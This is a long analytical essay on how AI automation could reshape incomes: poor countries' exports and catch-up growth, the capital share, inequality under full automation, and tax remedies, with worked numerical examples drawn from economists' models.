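Better algorithms can make AI more capable without any more chips or electricity. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI models' abilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations. Even Horinger could do 10^26 calculations in about a week at its theoretical peak of 1.6 × 10^20 per second, or in ten weeks if real training ran at a tenth of that speed.

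*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. This lowers the resources needed for a given result, but it may not lower total use, because people find more uses for computing when each calculation achieves more. The high rent of old H100 chips suggests this is happening. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

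Some improvements in algorithms also help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses how the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares with the older design it replaced. In small training runs of about 10^15 calculations, switching to the Transformer was worth a sixfold increase in computing power. At 10^17 it was worth a 28-fold increase, and at the size of run for which Google's researchers introduced it in 2017, an estimated 91-fold increase. If a shortage of chips or energy stopped the growth of computing power, progress in algorithms might slow as well, so better algorithms are not a fully independent way around the limit.

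### Whether machines can reproduce without workers

Machines can multiply until resources run out only if people are not needed to build them. Trammell proposes tracking this with the network-adjusted capital share, the fraction of a product's price that goes to owners of capital rather than workers after tracing purchases back through the whole supply chain.

Suppose a factory sells a chip for $100. It pays its workers $10, its owners keep $40, and $50 goes to suppliers. Capital appears to receive four-fifths of what the factory adds. But the suppliers pay 30 cents of each dollar to workers, keep 20 and spend 50 on supplies from similar firms. If s is capital's share of a dollar paid to a supplier, then s = 0.2 + 0.5s, so s is 40%. For the chip as a whole, capital's share is 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 60%. With many industries, the same calculation is

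s = (I − A)⁻¹ c,

where c lists the fraction of revenue that each industry's owners keep, A is a table of the fractions that each industry pays to every other, and I is the identity matrix.

In a podcast interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that if the share reached one for some product, production of it would continue even if everyone on Earth died. That would matter for chips, which could then drive automation elsewhere, and for drones, because a government that could make them without workers would depend less on its people. He found that the share had hardly changed for any product, and for semiconductors it has always been about one half.

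More recent figures are consistent with this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, updated in July 2026, reports that the share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and that the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Of the tracker's 12 indicators of an economic transformation, six give no evidence of one, four give mild evidence, including a small rise in the growth of electricity generation, and two give strong evidence. Those two, capital's share of all income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that began long before modern AI. Such trends can count as strong evidence because the method compares the indicators with their 2010 levels. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, also told Patel that the fall in labour's share may come from changes in accounting.

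The measure has weaknesses. It depends on who receives the money, not on whether the work is necessary, so it could be close to one even if production still needed Korinek and Juelfs's worker at the switch. Large profits like Nvidia's count as income from capital, so a chip shortage could raise the measure without any automation. The American government publishes figures detailed enough to show semiconductors just once every five years, so the present boom will appear in them late. Trammell looked only at the United States, and says the change might appear earlier in Japan, where many industries are more automated.

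## Countries that export cheap labour or raw materials: what automation does to their income

Most of the income from the AI boom has gone to companies in a few rich countries. Poorer countries mainly sell goods made with cheap labour, such as clothing, or raw materials, such as copper and oil. If natural resources became the limit on output, countries that export cheap labour should lose and those that export raw materials should gain. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) use two small models in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* to show that both groups could lose.

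### When machines replace the labour a country sells

In the first model, a poor country owns no capital and exports goods that its workers make. Rich countries combine these goods with their capital to produce what everyone consumes. World output is

Y = K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is the world's capital and L is all unskilled workers, in rich and poor countries together. Workers earn the fraction 1 − α of output. New technology raises α, which means that capital takes over some of the workers' tasks.

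In the model's units, firms adopt the technology only if there is more than one unit of capital per worker. World output then grows, which raises the wage, but labour's share shrinks, which lowers it. For a small change in α, the wage falls if

K/L < e^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose the world has 200 units of capital and 100 workers, half of them in the poor country, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

| | Before | New technology, same capital | After investment |
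|---|---|---|---|
| World capital | 200 | 200 | 359 |
| World output | 132 | 141 | 189 |
| Wage | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Poor country's income | 40 | 35 | 47 |
| Rich countries' income | 92 | 106 | 142 |

At first the world becomes 7% richer and the poor country 11% poorer. Rich countries gain about three times what the poor country loses, so they could compensate it and still be better off. Within one country, a government could arrange this through taxes, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do it between countries.

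The poor country would have gained if there had been more than about six units of capital per worker, because labour would then have been so scarce that saving some of it raised the wage. It could also have avoided a loss by owning more capital. In this example a country loses only if it owns less than about 0.94 units per worker, a little under half the world average. Korinek and Stiglitz think China may have changed enough to be among the winners.

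In the last column, the technology has raised the return on capital, and people have invested until the return has fallen back to its old level. The wage ends 20% higher than it started. In that case, poor countries would suffer only a temporary loss, though it could last a long time if automation kept advancing faster than investment.

Wages may never recover if production also needs land. Suppose capital gets 40% of income, and labour and land get 30% each. Automation then moves 10 percentage points of income from labour to capital. The wage falls by 29% at first and is still 4% below its old level once investment has caught up, while landowners' income has risen by 44%. In this example, a country with neither land nor capital would be permanently poorer.

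A loss of a few per cent matters most to people who have little to spare. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a crowded country that exports manufactured goods to buy food. If machines elsewhere made those goods more cheaply, its wages might fall below what people need to survive, and the country could return to the conditions Malthus described.

### When technology saves the resources a country sells

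The second model has the same form. An exporter owns all natural resources, N, and rich countries combine them with their skilled labour, L:

Y = L^γ · N^(1−γ).

Technology that saves resources raises γ. Firms adopt it if there is less than one unit of resources per skilled worker, and the exporter loses from a small change if

N/L > e^(−1/(1−γ)).

The table shows what happens with 100 skilled workers when γ rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

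| Units of resources | Exporter's income before | Exporter's income after | Skilled workers' income before | Skilled workers' income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.3 | 24.4 | 45.5 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 21.6 |

With 50 units of resources, the exporter loses a fifth of its income although world output rises. With 2 units, the shortage limits output so much that economising on resources makes each unit more valuable. The exporter gains when there are fewer than about six units.

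Real exporters are unlikely to be in the second position. If resources earned 5% of income, the threshold would be e^(−20), or about two billionths of a unit per worker, so in this model almost any technology that replaced resources with skilled labour would hurt the exporter. Korinek and Stiglitz are thinking of oil states that use their revenue to import food and other essentials. These states would lose their oil income but keep the problems that many oil exporters have. A worldwide move away from fossil fuels would affect them in much the same way.

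### Which prediction is right for resource owners

Resource owners receive the gains in the resource argument because machines replace workers but still need land and energy. They lose in the second model, where technology replaces the resources themselves.

Korinek and Stiglitz analyse extreme cases in an economy that uses labour, capital and natural resources. If capital can replace labour perfectly, resource owners receive all the long-run gains from higher productivity, as in their 2017 model. If capital can replace natural resources perfectly, the return on capital fixes the price of resources, and workers receive all the gains.

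AI could well replace some cheap labour and some raw materials, but its effect on total demand for resources also depends on how fast output grows. Suppose better software and machines cut the energy needed per unit of output by 3% a year. Total energy use then falls by about 1% a year if output grows by 2%, but rises by 16% a year if output grows by 20%. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledged that data centres use a lot of energy, but expected overall demand for energy and natural resources to fall. That is plausible at ordinary growth rates, but much less so if full automation makes growth explosive.

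The two predictions may therefore apply at different times. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell expects nearly all income to go to owners of natural resources only when technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, their share could stay near today's 5% for a long time. An exporter's prices could fall for decades before the predicted shortage makes it rich.

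Korinek and Stiglitz expect exporters of oil to fare very differently from exporters of rare-earth metals. Solar power, for instance, reduces the need for oil but increases the need for some metals.

Even a valuable resource may do little for the people who live near it. Resource income equal to five per cent of world output would be about $6 trillion a year. Divided among the poorer half of the world's population, it would come to about $1,500 each, slightly more than a year's minimum wage in a Bangladeshi garment factory. That would be a large gain for the very poorest, but they don't own the resources. Trammell notes that foreigners own much of the developing world's natural wealth, including about half of South Africa's.

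Automated mines could worsen the resource curse. According to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, extraction would need hardly any workers, only legal permission, so whoever controlled the government would collect all the money. That would make a coup more rewarding.

### Why catch-up growth could end

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Rich countries need new technology to grow, whereas poor ones can import existing equipment and methods and give them to workers who had been producing very little. Foreign companies have paid for much of this to save money on wages.

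Cheng (2025), in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies*, compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. Over 300 working days, a factory with 1,000 employees saves about $44 million by hiring the cheaper workers. If machines cut the workforce to 20, the saving falls to less than $1 million, and the cost of shipping and slower delivery could easily exceed it. The company then has little reason to produce abroad.

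The country would also lose a source of skills, because far fewer people learn on the job in a factory with 20 employees. Cheng stresses that people who assemble electronics pick up precision manufacturing and quality control, and later take those skills to other companies or start their own. South Korea moved in this way from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s.

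If machines could do all the work, a country's income would depend mainly on how much capital its people owned. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. A country with $300,000 of capital per person would always have 30 times the income per person of a country with $10,000, if both earned 20% a year on their capital and reinvested the same fraction of that income.

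But the poorer country in this example grows as fast as the richer one, so it stops catching up without becoming poorer. However, people who owned no capital would gain nothing from the growth, and richer countries might outbid everyone else for food and energy. Trammell also expects that robot factories could operate almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need educated workers nearby. Poor countries might attract many of them, but most of the profit would go to foreign owners. The host country would receive rent for the land and whatever tax it could charge without driving the factories elsewhere.

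Before full automation, wages may stagnate for a long time. Schlogl and Sumner adapt Lewis's model of surplus labour by dividing an economy into jobs that are easy to automate and jobs that are hard to automate. Each new machine acts like an additional worker in the first group, lowering wages there and pushing people into the second group, where they compete with those already in it. In Lewis's model, wages start to rise once the factories have absorbed the surplus workers. Schlogl and Sumner see no such turning point when there are "unlimited supplies of artificial labor", because the number of machines doesn't depend on population growth.

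The supply of machines is unlimited only as long as building them is profitable, however, and low wages make it less profitable. A worker who earns $3 a day costs $900 a year. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year even without interest, electricity and repairs, so it would have to replace more than four such workers. Schlogl and Sumner themselves note that many jobs in poor countries are routine and so technically easier to automate, but that low wages weaken the incentive to do it. Machines would still threaten these workers if they were cheap enough in rich countries to bring the factories back there.

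People also export their labour by moving abroad and sending money home. According to The Argument, the strongest case for letting workers in is that they benefit the receiving country's economy. A rich country that needed fewer workers would have less reason to admit them.

### Jobs in factories and offices so far

Factory work was becoming harder to get in poor countries long before today's AI. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 2016 that manufacturing's share of jobs had peaked in countries like Britain and Sweden at an income of about $14,000 per person in 1990 prices, but in India and much of Africa at about $700. Asian exporters of manufactured goods largely escaped this trend, so new machinery did not make it inevitable. Rodrik blamed trade as well as technology.

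Schlogl and Sumner cite evidence from 35 countries that productivity growth reduces employment growth more than it used to. An additional percentage point of productivity growth reduced employment growth by 0.07 points in the 1960s and 0.54 points in the 2000s. They also cite an Asian Development Bank estimate that modern machinery and computers removed 101 million jobs a year in 12 Asian economies between 2005 and 2015, while higher demand created 134 million a year.

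Estimates of how many jobs AI threatens in poor countries depend on the type of technology. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones. For generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, the estimated share is 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries (World Bank, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, 2026) and about 14.2% in rich ones (Kitson, *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows*, 2026). Ten years earlier, the World Bank had estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be automated, a higher share than in rich countries.

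The older figure includes routine physical work, which is common in poor countries, whereas generative AI mostly affects office work, which is rarer there. The new figures are therefore reassuring about chatbots but are of little use for judging the effects of robots.

Office jobs matter to poor countries out of proportion to their number, because several governments saw them as a replacement for factory jobs. Cheng reports that Kenya wants to create a million jobs in outsourced services within five years, and that Rwanda set out in 2013 to become the "Singapore of Africa". Call centres are the clearest test of these plans so far.

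Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that the world had 5.3% fewer call-centre workers in October 2026 than at the peak in December 2023. Employment grew year on year in every quarter from 2009 until the last eight, when it fell. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. Of the call-centre workers in these countries who change jobs, only about a tenth move to better-paid technical work, while half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

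The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, or 3.7%, and now employ 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). But the Philippine total includes back-office work and ends in 2025, while the steepest fall in the worldwide figures came in the latest quarter of 2026. Companies may also cut expensive staff in rich countries first and continue to move work abroad. Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call centres were still hiring, and quoted the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI translation makes it easier to trade labour between countries.

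It is too early to know whether Philippine call centre employment will keep growing. In a study cited by The Straits Times, AI assistance let customer support workers solve 15% more problems an hour. At that rate, the same number of calls needs 13% fewer people, so the Philippine industry can keep adding jobs only if its workload grows by more than 15%. The industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. A bill in the American Congress aims to keep call centres in the United States and, if passed, could reduce Philippine employment even if AI replaced nobody.

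### What poor countries could gain

The World Bank is much more optimistic than Korinek and Stiglitz because it focuses on what poor countries lack. A country with too few doctors, agricultural advisers and teachers could use AI to spread their knowledge cheaply. The World Bank estimates that this would make one in six jobs in developing economies more productive.

Some projects already show gains. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images allowed a clinic to screen 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease. AI weather forecasts saved farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each. A text-message tutoring system in Ghana gave students nearly a year's extra progress in mathematics for as little as $5 each.

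These are selected successes. An AI tool trained on data from rich countries did badly in Nigeria, where it recommended too many laboratory tests. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Many places also lack the electricity or literacy the tools need. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and almost 90% of ten-year-olds in the region can't read a simple text.

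Cheaper imports would help as well, but Korinek and Stiglitz's models already include that benefit, because they measure income by the goods it can buy. It matters more that the models leave out what people in a country produce for one another. Bangladesh's exports are worth roughly a tenth of its output, so if their price fell by 11%, as the wage did in the first example, the direct loss would be only about 1% of national income. Most of the damage would come later, because companies would not build new factories there.

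Much local work, such as farming, building, nursing and cutting hair, is also hard to automate or too badly paid to be worth automating. If AI made food farming more productive, Lewis's reasoning implies that factory wages would rise too. The country's exports would then become more expensive while automation elsewhere made competing goods cheaper. The country would still need exports to pay for fuel, medicines and machines from abroad, including the equipment that runs the AI.

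## Who owns the machines and the land: inequality when wages no longer matter

Countries and households that could no longer sell their labour would depend on what they owned. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel work out how this would affect inequality. They take the question from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that large fortunes grow faster than everyone else's income unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs destroy them. The rich save a larger share of their income, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and buy assets that small savers can't. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated economy.

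### Why saving by the rich raised wages

As long as machines need people to run them, each additional machine is worth a little less than the last and makes workers worth a little more. Trammell and Patel compare capital to wells in a desert. An owner who digs a new well earns more, but if all the owners dig enough wells, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and the people who drink it benefit.

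In a hypothetical economy, output is 100, of which owners of capital receive 40 and workers 60. If the owners double their capital and the number of workers stays the same, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

| | Output | Income of capital owners | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After, with an elasticity of 0.5 | 125 | 31 | 94 |
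| After, with an elasticity of 2 | 136 | 66 | 70 |

With the low elasticity, the owners have twice as much capital but over a fifth less income, while with the high one they receive most of the gain. Piketty believed that the elasticity had been above one for centuries. Trammell and Patel disagree, as do most other economists, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Once machines can do every job, a shortage of workers no longer limits their use, and saving by the rich no longer corrects the inequality it creates.

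### From a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.95

Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. On this scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.42 means that the incomes of two people picked at random differ on average by 84% of the average income. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from wealth and everyone held the same mixture of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to 0.75.

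But rich and poor people own different things. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which don't produce chips, robots or energy. Automation would mainly raise the income of companies, and ownership of public shares is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2023 the richest 1% of households owned 54% of these shares, the next 9% owned 39%, and the poorer half owned 1%. The poorer half's share was still about 1.1% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in shares and mutual funds, or roughly $100 million per household, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

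Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Their figure is an illustration, not a model result, but the ownership figures make it plausible for an economy with no wages and no redistribution.

It would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Suppose capital returns 20% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of this income while another reinvests half. If the first family starts with ten times as much capital, it has about 140 times as much after 50 years. Returns would probably differ too, because ordinary savers can rarely buy shares in private companies, which have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. New entrepreneurs now overtake some old fortunes, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI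 systems that somebody already owned.

By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about private companies. He told Patel that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public soon, and that AI might make it cheaper for other companies to do the same.

### Owners of machines and owners of land

These figures describe an economy in which capital limits production, so most income goes to shareholders. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect this outcome in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, production needs physical equipment and instructions from people or AI. Companies can copy software onto any computer, so equipment grows more slowly than software and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%. The model leaves out land, so it can't show what would happen if land ran short.

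If natural resources were the limit, the income would go to different people. In most countries the state owns the oil and minerals underground, so it would receive much of the money first, and its citizens would depend on whether it shared that money as Norway and Alaska do. Private land would matter more, but this would help ordinary homeowners less than one might expect, because most of the price of a typical house pays for the building and for being near other people. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If the economy needed land for solar panels, a quarter-acre plot would be worth as much as $230 of that pasture.

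The winners would be governments, large landowners and the shareholders of mining and energy companies. It is hard to say whether incomes would be more unequal than in an economy limited by capital, because much would depend on governments. Escaping poverty would be harder, though, because people can save up for newly built machines but have to buy land from owners who already know what it will earn.

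### How far machines can multiply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income to 60% or 70%, but objects that a rising share need not reach 100%. For it to approach 100% while people still earn something, machines would have to keep multiplying faster than workers forever, and investors would keep building them only while the returns were high enough. He assumes that savers want about 3% a year for waiting and that AI hardware loses up to 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete. At a 30% loss, a machine has to earn 33 cents a year for every dollar it cost, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land could push the return below that.

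In a simple case, machines do exactly what people do, and output equals (people + machines)^0.95 × land^0.05, with a fixed amount of land. Each new machine slightly lowers the return on machines, and building would stop when that return reaches 33%.

| Return on the first machine | Work done when building stops (people alone = 1) | Labour's share of output | Labour's share of income left after replacing machines |
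|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 5.7 | 17% | 58% |
| 40% | 47 | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | about 4,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Albrecht is right that building can stop while labour still has a share. At an initial return of 36%, workers receive most of the income that people can spend, but at 40% they receive only 13%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how productive the machines are. Landowners receive 5% of output in every row, but about a third of the spendable income in the last two, because machine owners spend most of their income on new machines. Rapid obsolescence could make land more important than its 5% share of output suggests.

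Obsolescence can also encourage later investment. A chip loses value mainly because next year's chip does more for the same money, which raises the return on the next purchase. Suppose a dollar spent on machines earns 20 cents a year and the price of machines falls by 30% a year. If the work they do keeps its value, a dollar spent two years later earns 41 cents a year, and building starts again. Building stops for good only if the value of the work falls as fast as the price of the machines, as the value of ordinary computing did for decades.

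Trammell accepts that the capital share could shrink if people ran out of uses for what machines make, but he expects it to be high, partly because tastes differ. Someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore space, saves more than other people and eventually owns most of the wealth. That person's purchases then largely determine where income goes. Alex Imas, whom Patel interviewed with him, replied that rich industrialists have usually ended up building libraries or buying status, though Patel thought this was because they died.

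### Taxing capital while people still work

Trammell and Patel conclude that a high, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht's second objection is that such a tax would hurt workers while production still needed them, because people would save less.

Suppose that savers insist on 5% a year after tax, and that capital receives a third of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy where machines never wear out. With a 50% tax on capital income, machines must earn 10% before tax. People let the stock of machines shrink until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn this, which leaves about 35% of the original capital. Output falls from 100 to 71, and wages fall from 67 to 47. The tax raises 12, so even if the government gives all of it to workers, they have 59, less than the 67 they earned before the tax. The loss would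 be smaller if savers were willing to accept a lower return, and Albrecht acknowledges that his assumption may not hold.

Trammell and Patel are mostly writing about a later period. On 9 January 2026, the day after Albrecht's reply, Trammell defined full automation as a state in which machines can make everything and capital is abundant. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour in an economy where it already has. But governments won't know exactly when full automation arrives, and Albrecht's calculation shows that taxing capital too early could make workers poorer.

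Trammell and Patel concede that the tax would have a drawback even after full automation. Today, lower saving makes an economy poorer but does not permanently slow its growth, which comes from better technology. When machines multiply without workers, growth depends on saving, so a tax that discourages saving could slow growth permanently. People without capital could still be better off under the tax, since they would have no wages to lose.

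A tax on profits might not slow the replacement of workers either. In the model from *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is good for them collectively, because laid-off workers buy less from everyone. If a firm earns $100 by automating and $80 by keeping its staff, a 50% tax leaves it with $50 or $40, so it still prefers to automate. Basic income doesn't change this choice. A tax on each automated task would, but it would also discourage useful machines.

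### Whether most people would be rich anyway

*Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that living standards can rise while wages fall. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible. Barnett had already written for Epoch AI that people could live on dividends and government payments, and the essay adds historical precedents. When machines made farms and factories more productive, families stopped sending their children to work, and social spending in rich countries has risen from less than 10% of output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35%. The essay also compares humanity's future with Qatar, where citizens are about 6% of the workforce and receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. But Qatar pays for those pensions largely with state-owned gas, so it is an example of shared ownership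 more than of abundant labour.

Their case assumes that most families own enough to benefit. Suppose that the poorer half of American households now earn 13% of national income, nearly all from work. If all income came from shares and they still owned 1% of them, the economy would have to become 13 times as large to match their present income. This would take about 14 years at 20% annual growth and 87 years at 3%. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

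Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small in rich democracies because governments would support them. They calculate that if output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year, using only about 13% of the larger output. But Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *The future of tax policy* that about three-quarters of federal revenue now comes from labour. Revenue would not grow in step with output unless the government first found something else to tax.

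Barnett and his co-authors also argue that the rich have little political power, since they have failed to prevent progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. That failure is good evidence about economies that need their workers, but weaker evidence about one that doesn't, for the reasons Drago and Laine give in *The Intelligence Curse*.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if machines could do everything, everyone could have everything, and it would matter little who owned the robots. He also expects people to go on paying for human company, art and courtship. But the owners would not have to give away what their machines made, and land and energy would still have a price. Mowshowitz, who is not enthusiastic about redistribution, accepts that people without capital would starve if nobody gave them anything.

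He does not think inequality itself would be the problem. A person with a secure income of $10 million a year could live very well while someone else owned a galaxy, and in such a rich economy a very small tax would keep everyone comfortable. The family in the earlier example that reinvests only half its income still becomes more than 100 times richer in 50 years. Patel disagrees because he finds such large inherited differences hard to justify. Mowshowitz takes seriously one argument against inequality, that the rich can turn their money into political power.

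Thompson and Mowshowitz both find it odd to imagine AI systems that can do everything but leave human property law unchanged. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own capital, they would invest it better than people and end up with nearly all of it. This objection applies to the optimistic forecast as much as the pessimistic one, because people who planned to live on their shares would lose them too.

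### Which remedies fit which limit

A tax or ownership scheme helps most when it covers whatever is scarce.

| Remedy | If capital is the limit | If natural resources are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Reaches most income, but investors can move abroad and may save less | Works if it includes land, which can't move |
| Inheritance tax | Slows the growth of family fortunes | The same, including landed estates |
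| Land and resource tax | Raises little | Could raise most of what the government needs |
| Public compute | Gives the public part of the main income | Gives little, unless the public also owns land and energy |
| Shares for everyone | Gives people part of the main income | Works if the shares include land and resources |
| Basic income | Works if taxes on capital or its owners' spending pay for it | Has to rise with the price of food, housing and energy |

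Investors can avoid a national capital tax by putting new money in other countries. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and all new investment goes to the one without the tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the untaxed country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their capital taxes, but a country that refused might soon outgrow all the others combined and have little to fear from them.

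Inheritance taxes do less to discourage saving, because about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend themselves. But the taxes would raise little if medicine kept the rich alive indefinitely, as Mowshowitz expects. Fortunes can also pass into foundations, which in the United States have to spend only 5% of their assets each year. A foundation earning a 20% return could spend that much and still grow by about 15% a year.

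A land tax does not reduce the amount of land, and landowners can't move their land abroad. But the tax can't raise more than the land earns, because nobody would want to own land that cost more in tax than it brought in. If natural resources earn 5% of output, an 80% tax on that income raises 4% of output. If resources became scarce and their share rose to 50%, the same tax would raise 40%. A government could introduce the tax now without slowing growth much, but until resources became scarce, it would barely tax the income of machine owners.

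Consumption taxes avoid much of the damage Albrecht describes because they don't penalise saving. Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on them first, along with taxes on rents from sources such as land and monopoly. They suggest taxing each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount spent. For now, they advise against taxing computing hardware, which they compare to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. But a consumption tax doesn't touch capital that its owner never spends.

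It would also miss AI systems that reinvested everything they earned. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxation as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how willing people are to wait. Growiec and colleagues add that untaxed income has the same effect on inequality within a country whether it goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI.

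Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, which, like giving everyone shares, would address ownership directly. Public data centres would have to cover the same costs as private ones, so they would earn much more than those costs only while computing remained scarce. Another way to create public ownership is an equity tax, which companies pay in shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal to apply one to AI firms. If every company gave up a fifth of its shares and the government divided them equally among households, the poorer half of households would own about 11% of all shares instead of 1%, and the Gini coefficient for shares would fall from 0.9 to about 0.72.

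Choosing the right companies is difficult because today's leading AI firms may not end up with the profits. Trammell would prefer the government to raise a broad tax and buy shares for everyone, rather than take them from a few famous firms. Some people might also sell their shares and spend the money, so he and Patel consider limiting how fast people may use up the assets that they and their heirs will live on.

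Basic income is simpler and can start immediately, whereas shares take time to pay out. Growiec and his co-authors favour linking basic income to capital income, so that it grows as machines replace workers. Imas worries that people living on a government cheque would depend on whoever won the next election, and thinks shares would protect them better because the shares would be their private property.

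This protection depends on who can influence the state. Trammell and Patel suggest that people whom the economy doesn't need might still have power because of their ability to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses. Mowshowitz agrees with the AI researcher Jan Kulveit that this ability would shrink along with people's share of capital. If a state could safely ignore its citizens, it could cancel their shares as easily as it could stop sending them cheques.
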